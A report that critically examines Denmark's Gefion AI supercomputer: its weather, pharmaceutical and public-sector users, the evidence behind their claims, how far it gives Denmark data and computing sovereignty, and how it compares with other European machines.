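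DMI used the pilot to build such a model for its own region within a few months. DCAI's *DMI to use Gefion supercomputer in multi-year agreement* states that the model runs in minutes and "approaches" the accuracy of the physical model for temperature and wind, so it was still somewhat less accurate. DCAI also calls it "competitive", but gives no test period and no average error in degrees or metres per second, and says only that the training data was large. Nobody outside the project can therefore tell how much accuracy DMI gives up for the speed.

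The AI model also covered fewer variables than the physical one. DMI had yet to add precipitation, cloud cover and estimates of uncertainty, although heavy rain matters a great deal for public warnings. The trade magazine Teknisk Fokus reported that DMI had expected this narrower coverage from the start. In return, DMI hoped that faster forecasts would give emergency services a few extra hours to prepare for dangerous weather.

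The results were good enough for DMI to sign a three-year agreement with DCAI, announced on 18 March 2025, according to AIwire's *Danish Meteorological Institute Expands AI Weather Research with Gefion Supercomputing Agreement* (2025). A public institute's decision to keep using Gefion after a free pilot is better evidence of its usefulness than praise in a press release. The agreement covers further development, and DCAI expects AI to work alongside the physical models.

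DMI needed many connected GPUs, but probably not all of Gefion's original 1,528. Bris, a regional weather model for Scandinavia with 246 million parameters, trained on 128 GPUs in parallel, according to LUMI's operators. That is a twelfth of Gefion's original number, though the two machines use different chips. DMI also trains AI weather models on LUMI, so it had another way to do this kind of work, though Gefion gives it more capacity close to home. At a LUMI workshop, DMI staff cut the time for one pass through the training data from 72 seconds to 50, partly by processing more data at once.

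### Cordulus and the 63% claim

Cordulus, a Danish company that sells local forecasts to farmers and other businesses, used an AI model to predict rain 63% more accurately than "traditional forecasts", according to DCAI's *Cordulus boosts local weather forecast accuracy by 63% with AI model*. DCAI does not say which forecasts those were, where and when the test took place, or how accuracy was measured.

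The meaning of the 63% figure depends on how accuracy was measured. If accuracy is the share of hours in which the forecast correctly predicts whether it will rain, a 63% increase is possible only if the old forecast was right less than about 61% of the time. A forecast of constant dry weather would do better than that, since most hours are dry. The figure more likely refers to a reduction in error, such as the average difference between predicted and measured rainfall. A fall from 1 millimetre to 0.37 would be a 63% reduction.

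Cordulus has also advertised forecasts that are 48% more precise, in *48% more precise farmers weather forecasts*, and "up to 52% more precision", in *Accelerate your success with local weather data*. These figures may be for different models or weather variables.

Cordulus' *Weather intelligence for smarter decisions* describes using AI and weather station measurements to correct physics-based regional forecasts. If the new model works the same way, the baseline may be the uncorrected regional forecast. Local measurements could then account for much of the gain, and the correction might need far less computing than a complete weather model. Cordulus has not published how many GPU hours it used.

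### Drug companies and start-ups

Pharmaceutical companies have so far announced agreements to use Gefion. Novo Nordisk signed a multiyear deal to process large datasets on it, aiming to find new treatments faster, PR Newswire reported. DCAI has also announced deals with Lundbeck, which specialises in brain diseases, and Zealand Pharma. Another customer, Orbis Medicines, is developing macrocycles, ring-shaped molecules that it hopes to turn into pills.

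Drug development typically takes ten years or more, so it is too early to expect a new drug from Gefion. The four companies' announcements don't report any earlier signs of progress either, such as a model that picks out promising molecules better than existing software does, or a candidate that has entered laboratory tests. Drug companies often keep such results secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders may not learn for years whether Gefion helped. It is equally hard to judge how much the companies need Gefion, because large drug companies can rent GPUs from cloud providers, and many models of proteins and small molecules run on a few servers.

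Go Autonomous makes software that reads the orders and requests companies receive by email. It had previously adapted other developers' models, but used Gefion to train its own for the first time. According to DCAI's *Go Autonomous unleashes next-gen AI with the power of Gefion*, the new model turns a 48-hour manual process into an almost immediate one. Go Autonomous's chief executive, Bjarke Ruse Sejersen, said the model was outperforming "every existing model out there".

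The 48 hours are a poor measure of Gefion's contribution because they refer to people handling emails by hand, and Go Autonomous's older models may already have been much faster. Counting the mistakes the old and new models make on the same emails would be a useful test, but the company has shown no such comparison. Sejersen's boast also dates quickly, since general-purpose models have improved greatly since 2025.

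### Other research

At least one more paper credits Gefion. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses school-level maths problems to examine whether the reasoning that language models write out before a correct answer is valid. The researchers did part of the computation on Gefion and also used LUMI and LEONARDO, a EuroHPC machine in Italy, but they don't specify how much of the work ran on each.

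More papers may come from the 37 projects that received vouchers in 2025. According to DCAI, the projects' subjects include medical images, vaccines, plants, ecology and new materials, and the recipients include the Danish Cancer Society and Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's institute for infectious diseases. Their computing time was due to run out around the end of 2025, so many of the results could still be in preparation.

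### From research to public services

Since December 2025 Gefion has also run finished AI systems. One is Netcompany's EASLEY AI, a platform on which public authorities can build and operate AI assistants, for example to help staff with casework. In *Denmark leads the way in sovereign AI* (2025), Netcompany promised to gradually move all its AI products to Gefion. According to EconoTimes, the company has since told investors that Gefion has users in defence, health care and research. Neither statement includes how many authorities or employees use EASLEY AI, or how much time they save.

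This work doesn't require a supercomputer. The parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model fit into two H100s, and Netcompany can add servers as the number of users grows. The largest open models need more memory. One with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter. That is too much for a server with eight H100s, but it fits in one with eight B300s, which has more than 2 terabytes of GPU memory. Computerworld reported that Gefion's new B300 cluster focuses on such models and generative AI. The cluster has 128 chips, while the leading American AI companies use hundreds of thousands, so Computerworld was far off when it wrote that the cluster would bring Gefion level with several large American AI companies.

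Netcompany justified the move by saying that AI could bring Denmark's public sector up to DKK 55 billion a year in productivity gains by 2040, equivalent to about 100,000 full-time jobs. It attributed these figures only to "estimates", without naming a study, author or method. DCAI's *Denmark leads the way in sovereign AI* repeats the figures, also without a source.

DKK 55 billion divided by 100,000 jobs is DKK 550,000 per job, a plausible annual cost for a public employee, so the estimate seems to value the working hours AI could save at what the staff cost. Authorities would realize that gain only if they cut the jobs or used the time for something equally valuable. An employee who saves ten minutes a day in scattered moments may not get any more done. The companies also mention no deduction for software, computing or the time people spend checking the AI's work.

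Netcompany added that "the same potential" exists across the EU, where generative AI could raise public-sector productivity by 10%, worth about EUR 100 billion a year. The DKK 55 billion figure doesn't match this estimate. It is about EUR 7.4 billion, or 7% of the EU total, but Denmark has just over 1% of the EU's population and about 2% of its economy. The two figures must cover different parts of the public sector, different years or different uses of AI.

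Even if the Danish figure is right, it covers what AI as a whole might achieve by 2040, whichever computers it runs on. An authority could save the same hours with an assistant in another data centre if the law and its own security rules let it put its data there. Netcompany's argument for Gefion depends on that condition. It believes authorities have held back because most AI models and infrastructure are outside Europe.

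## How far Gefion makes Denmark's computing sovereign

The argument for running Danish public services on Gefion rather than in another data centre depends on what "sovereign" means, and people use the word in different senses. DCAI applies it to customers' data and workloads, which it promises will remain "under Danish sovereignty".

On NVIDIA's blog, Hogan defines sovereign AI more broadly, as a nation's capacity to produce AI with its own data, workforce, infrastructure and business networks. A country can meet that definition with imported chips, which suits NVIDIA because it sells them. According to B.T., Martin Lidegaard, Denmark's minister for business and competitiveness, said in November 2026 that Gefion was an investment in Europe's digital sovereignty and its ability to compete. He was concerned that Europe, as well as Denmark, should have access to enough computing power.

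A small server in a hospital basement would be sovereign in DCAI's sense but would provide almost no sovereignty in Lidegaard's, so it helps to judge each kind of control separately.

| Layer | Situation at Gefion | Danish or European control |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data | Copenhagen | Strong |
| Law over the operator | DCAI is a Danish company under Danish and EU law | Strong |
| Ownership | A Danish foundation, a state fund and Netcompany | Strong |
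| Building | Digital Realty, a US-based company | Partial |
| Chips and software | Mainly NVIDIA, with storage technology from other American companies | Weak |
| Capacity | 1,528 H100s and some newer chips | Enough for most research projects, too little for the largest models |

Danish ownership of DCAI is fairly secure. Foreigners can buy shares in Netcompany on the stock exchange, but even a takeover would give them only a minority stake in DCAI. Danish law also lets the state screen foreign investments in sensitive sectors.

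### The European Commission's yardstick

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) is a test for cloud services that EU institutions want to buy. Assessors grade a service on eight objectives, including its legal exposure and its supply chain. The grades run from SEAL-0, for a service entirely under non-EU control, to SEAL-4, for one with no critical dependency outside the EU. At SEAL-2, EU law is enforceable but "material non-EU dependencies" remain. At SEAL-3, non-EU parties have only marginal control. A service's overall grade is its lowest grade on any objective, according to arc42's *EU CSF*, a summary of the Commission's guidance.

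Gefion would probably do well on ownership, law and data. It is weaker on supply chain and technology, where assessors consider who makes the hardware, who writes the code that controls it, and how independent the EU is in processors and AI chips. NVIDIA designs Gefion's GPUs in the United States and has them made in Taiwan, and its CUDA software is mostly closed. A literal reading of the criteria could therefore put Gefion at SEAL-1.

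The Commission seems to apply its own framework less strictly. In April 2026 it awarded a EUR 180 million cloud contract to four providers (European Commission, *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained*, 2026). Bidders needed at least SEAL-2, and most winners reached SEAL-3 (Webhosting.today, *The EU Just Defined What Sovereign Cloud Means*, 2026). Yet one of the four is a Google joint venture, and European cloud companies also run largely on American-designed processors. SEAL-2 is therefore a reasonable estimate for Gefion, and SEAL-3 is possible, but the machine cannot reach SEAL-4 while it depends on NVIDIA.

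The Commission also calculates a percentage score to compare offers that pass the minimum. Supply chain counts for 20% and technology for 15%, so a provider with no marks on these two and full marks on the rest would score 65%.

In June 2026 the Commission proposed a law with a similar ladder, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). It would apply to most cloud providers that serve the public sector, which matters to Gefion because Netcompany offers AI services to authorities on it. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) describes four levels:

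- Level 1 requires infrastructure and customer data to be in the EU.
- Level 2 adds requirements on staff, certification and audits of the source code of non-EU software.
- Level 3 requires EU ownership and control, with exceptions for approved countries.
- Level 4 allows no such exceptions, and the provider must have effective control over all software components.

DCAI has the ownership that level 3 requires, but it could have trouble even at level 2, because auditing closed NVIDIA software would require NVIDIA's cooperation. Level 4 looks impossible. The proposal is more lenient about chips. European-made hardware is one of several things that can earn a bidder extra points in a public tender, with a suggested maximum of 15 points out of 120 for all of them combined.

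### If a US authority demands data

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, covers companies under US jurisdiction that provide communication, data storage or data processing services. With a warrant or another valid order, US authorities can make such a company hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. Storing data in Copenhagen therefore doesn't protect it from such an order if a company covered by the act controls it.

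Digital Realty has its headquarters in Texas, so US courts have jurisdiction over it. Its page about DCAI lists colocation among the services. In ordinary colocation, the landlord supplies space, power, cooling and connections, while the tenant owns and runs the computers and the landlord has no passwords to them. A US prosecutor could probably obtain the lease, the bills and the records of who entered the building, but would struggle to show that Digital Realty controls a hospital's genome data inside DCAI's servers.

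Servicefabric, the Digital Realty network through which some customers reach Gefion, is a more likely target because the company carries customers' traffic there, which makes it look more like a communications provider. If customers encrypt the connection, Digital Realty can see which systems exchange data, when and how much, but not the content.

American intelligence agencies can also use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the US government order service providers to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. In 2024 Congress extended it to companies with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, wording broad enough to cover many data centre landlords. That version was due to expire in April 2026, so its present reach depends on later legislation. It is also unclear whether the law could force a company to act inside a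 Danish building.

A landlord with only physical access to Gefion couldn't read much of its data. Someone who removed an encrypted drive would need the key to read it. Data in the memory of a running server are often unencrypted, but copying them takes special equipment and carries a high risk of discovery. Control of the encryption keys matters more than physical access. The Commission's framework favours services in which only the customer has effective control over the keys. In its public description of Gefion, DCAI promises customers "full control and ownership of their data" but doesn't mention keys.

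US authorities could also seek data directly from the organisations that use Gefion. Novo Nordisk does extensive business in the United States, so a court there could order it to produce its own files, whichever computer they are on. To get files from a Danish hospital, US authorities would normally have to ask Denmark for legal assistance, and Danish authorities would decide under Danish law. The GDPR generally recognises a foreign order for personal data only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty.

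Gefion therefore protects data much better than an American cloud, where the provider runs the computers and often has technical access to the data. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data from the company.

### If the United States cuts off chips or support

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries, including several EU members. Denmark was among 18 allies exempt from the caps, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May. But President Trump has demanded control of Greenland, so Denmark can't assume it would be exempt from future limits.

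An embargo would not switch off Gefion. DCAI has the H100s, and with the basic NVIDIA software on them it does not need NVIDIA's permission each time a job starts. NVIDIA said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported AI chips be able to verify their location. SLURM, which schedules Gefion's jobs, is open source, so DCAI could keep using and repairing it even though NVIDIA bought SLURM's main developer in December 2025.

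New deliveries would stop immediately, and so would DCAI's expansion. The lack of software updates would cause problems next. A research group can train the same kind of model for years on old software, but a service connected to the internet would become risky to run within months without security fixes. New AI models also tend to need recent versions of CUDA. Commercial software with a time-limited licence could stop working sooner, depending on DCAI's contracts.

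The chips would wear out slowly. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded about 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or GPU memory in 54 days, equivalent to about 9% of the chips per year. Many such faults disappear after a restart, so permanent losses should be lower. If Gefion lost 3% of its H100s a year and had no spares, about 1,310 of the 1,528 would still work after five years, compared with about 950 if it lost 9% a year.

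DCAI could move working parts between servers, and the French-owned Eviden, which assembled Gefion, has the expertise to help. But network switches and power supplies would also fail. Gefion could probably keep running as a research machine, with shrinking capacity, for about five years, by which time its chips would be far behind those in use elsewhere.

### Whether American hardware can give real autonomy

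Pernille Hoffmann, who runs Digital Realty in the Nordic countries, gives the simplest argument that Gefion can make Denmark's computing sovereign. According to DK Havenergi, she said that companies that don't want their data to leave Denmark can use Gefion and know that the data stay there. Her company earns money from Gefion, but the legal test above mostly supports her claim.

DCAI's ownership of Gefion also gives Denmark time. An American cloud company ordered to drop a customer can close the account the same day. The International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him, the Associated Press reported, though Microsoft said it had not stopped its services to the court. Nobody can close DCAI's account on its own computer, so Denmark would have years to find an alternative. DCAI also decides who uses Gefion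 and for what. No country is fully independent in this field. Even the United States relies on chip factories in Taiwan, which use Dutch machines.

Ellen Strålberg of the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet), however, has warned that the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which would be many times the size of Gefion, could make Europe dependent on the United States (Mehammer, 2026, *Europas KI-gigafabrikker kan bli avhengige av USA*). Her main concern is lock-in, because today's choices can have effects far into the future.

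Gefion can lock its users in to NVIDIA's chips. DCAI preinstalls NVIDIA's software for biotechnology and quantum simulation, and users write programs for NVIDIA's CUDA platform. The more of these programs they have, the more expensive it becomes to switch to another company's chips. The Copenhagen quantum group, for instance, would have to adapt its GPU code to run it on LUMI's AMD chips. DCAI owns its H100s but needs new chips every few years, and the US government could block each purchase.

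Hoffmann's argument is stronger for a hospital choosing where to analyse patient data next year. Strålberg's matters more for national policy over ten years, and local ownership does little to answer it. DCAI could reduce the risk by stocking spare parts and helping users write programs that also run on other chips. But Denmark cannot eliminate the risk, because AMD is American too and no European company yet sells a serious rival to NVIDIA's training chips.

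### Gefion among other European machines

Most comparable machines in Europe are public. They depend on the same few American suppliers as Gefion, but differ in who pays for them and how users get computing time.

| System | Funding and control | Size | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gefion | Company owned by a foundation, a state fund and Netcompany | 1,528 H100s, plus newer chips | Purchase, or grants from funders |
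| LUMI AI Factory, Finland | EuroHPC and six countries, including Denmark | New AI supercomputer, LUMI-AI | Application, free for many users |
| Arrhenius, Sweden | Swedish state and EuroHPC | 1,528 Grace-Hopper chips | Application, with peer review for large projects |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | British state, run by the University of Bristol | 5,448 Grace-Hopper chips | National resource for open research |
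| Bitten, Denmark | University of Southern Denmark with Danfoss and HPE | No GPU count announced | Danish researchers and students, through UCloud |

Denmark also belongs to one of the EU's AI factories. The European Commission's *Handlingsplan for AI-kontinentet* (2025) lists 13 of them, including one around the LUMI supercomputer whose members are Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland. This factory is meant to give start-ups, smaller companies, researchers and public bodies computing time and expert help, whether they are beginners or experienced developers. Danish users thus have a European alternative to Gefion, although the machine is in Finland and they share it with many others. LUMI's operator is a Finnish public company, so EU law applies but Danish authorities have no direct control.

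Sweden's systems show both the strengths and the limits of public funding. The *Annual Report 2025* of NAISS, the national supercomputing organisation, counts 3,352 research projects and at least 1,447 scientific papers that acknowledged its machines in a year. New users can easily get a small allocation, and 20 of the organisation's 48 full-time positions are for user support. But demand is well above supply, so NAISS rejects some proposals every year and often substantially cuts the largest requests.

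NAISS also runs Sweden's AI factory, Mimer, which was due to get a dedicated supercomputer around the end of 2026, and hosts the AI systems that the Wallenberg Foundation pays for. Sweden has therefore placed its foundation-funded machines under a public organisation, while the Novo Nordisk Foundation created a company.

Britain spent far more on its Isambard-AI supercomputer. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) puts the cost at over GBP 200 million for the hardware and data centre, and over GBP 300 million with five to six years of electricity and staff. The larger sum is about GBP 55,000 per GPU. Gefion's founders put in DKK 700 million for the initial costs alone, or roughly GBP 52,000 per GPU. These sums cover different things, but nothing in them suggests that the Danish model was cheaper. Denmark was also not alone in building quickly. The Bristol team took under four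 months from contract to operation for a first section with 168 GPUs, and opened the full machine in July 2025.

The Danish model is also unusual in its funding and in how researchers get computing time. A foundation could decide to build Gefion without waiting for an EU competition or a government budget. DCAI can sell time to a drug company without assessing whether its project deserves public support, and income from customers can pay for new chips. Publicly funded supercomputers offer free time to people with good ideas and no money, usually after scientists have judged their proposals, whereas researchers on Gefion depend on their own budgets or on a funder's priorities.

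Bitten, a machine in Sønderborg, fills part of that gap. Researchers and students at all Danish universities can use it through UCloud, a platform with more than 23,000 users, according to Danfoss, the Danish engineering company that helped build Bitten. University start-ups will also get access. Danfoss calls UCloud a sovereign solution under national and European control, but HPE, which supplied the infrastructure, is American, so this sovereignty is limited in the same way as Gefion's.

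The Commission plans up to five gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, which would greatly expand European computing. They would be public-private partnerships, and by June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest. A year later it still described them as future capacity, and Strålberg's warning in August 2026 was about choices still being made. So in late 2026, Danish users cannot yet use them instead of Gefion.

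### How much computing Denmark needs

Computerworld wrote in October 2026 that DCAI's next investment is supposed to bring Denmark into the same league as the American heavyweights. Denmark is still far from that. Gefion drew about 1.75 megawatts in its benchmark run. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. That is about 540 times as much, and the gap in computing power is probably wider because newer chips do more work per watt.

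Gefion was far smaller than the leading system even when it was new. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) counts a machine as an AI supercomputer only if it has at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it opens. In March 2025 the leader was the first Colossus, with 200,000 chips. Gefion's 1,528 H100s are less than 0.8% of that number, so a machine of its size that opened that month would have missed the threshold. The United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's total, but the researchers consider the distribution broadly representative.

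Danish demand is a better measure of Gefion's size than a comparison with Colossus, because Denmark doesn't need a machine that large to forecast its weather or run assistants for its caseworkers. EIFO's Peder Lundquist expects demand to grow at least sixfold in five years. Gefion is already nearly full, so with sixfold growth it will need the equivalent of about 9,200 H100s by 2031 to meet the same share of demand.

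The quarter of a billion kroner that DCAI is spending on hardware would cover part of this. At an assumed DKK 3.5 million per server, it would buy about 70 servers with 570 B300s. Each B300 can do a little over twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so together they would match roughly 1,300 H100s and nearly double the original machine's capacity. Some of the money will go to networks and storage, however. DCAI would need several more investments of this size to reach a sixfold increase, though better chips should let each investment add more computing power.

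Electricity is less of an obstacle. Six Gefions of the original design would draw about 10.5 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues found that AI supercomputers' performance per watt improved 1.34-fold each year, or 4.3-fold over five years. At that rate, a machine built five years after Gefion with six times its computing power would need about 2.4 megawatts, less than half the power available to Isambard-AI.

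But if the leading machines keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues measured, they will be almost 100 times as powerful in five years. Even if Gefion met all of Lundquist's forecast, it would then be about sixteen times further behind them than it is now. Denmark would have enough computing of its own for research, public services and adapting existing models, but would depend on others for the most capable models.
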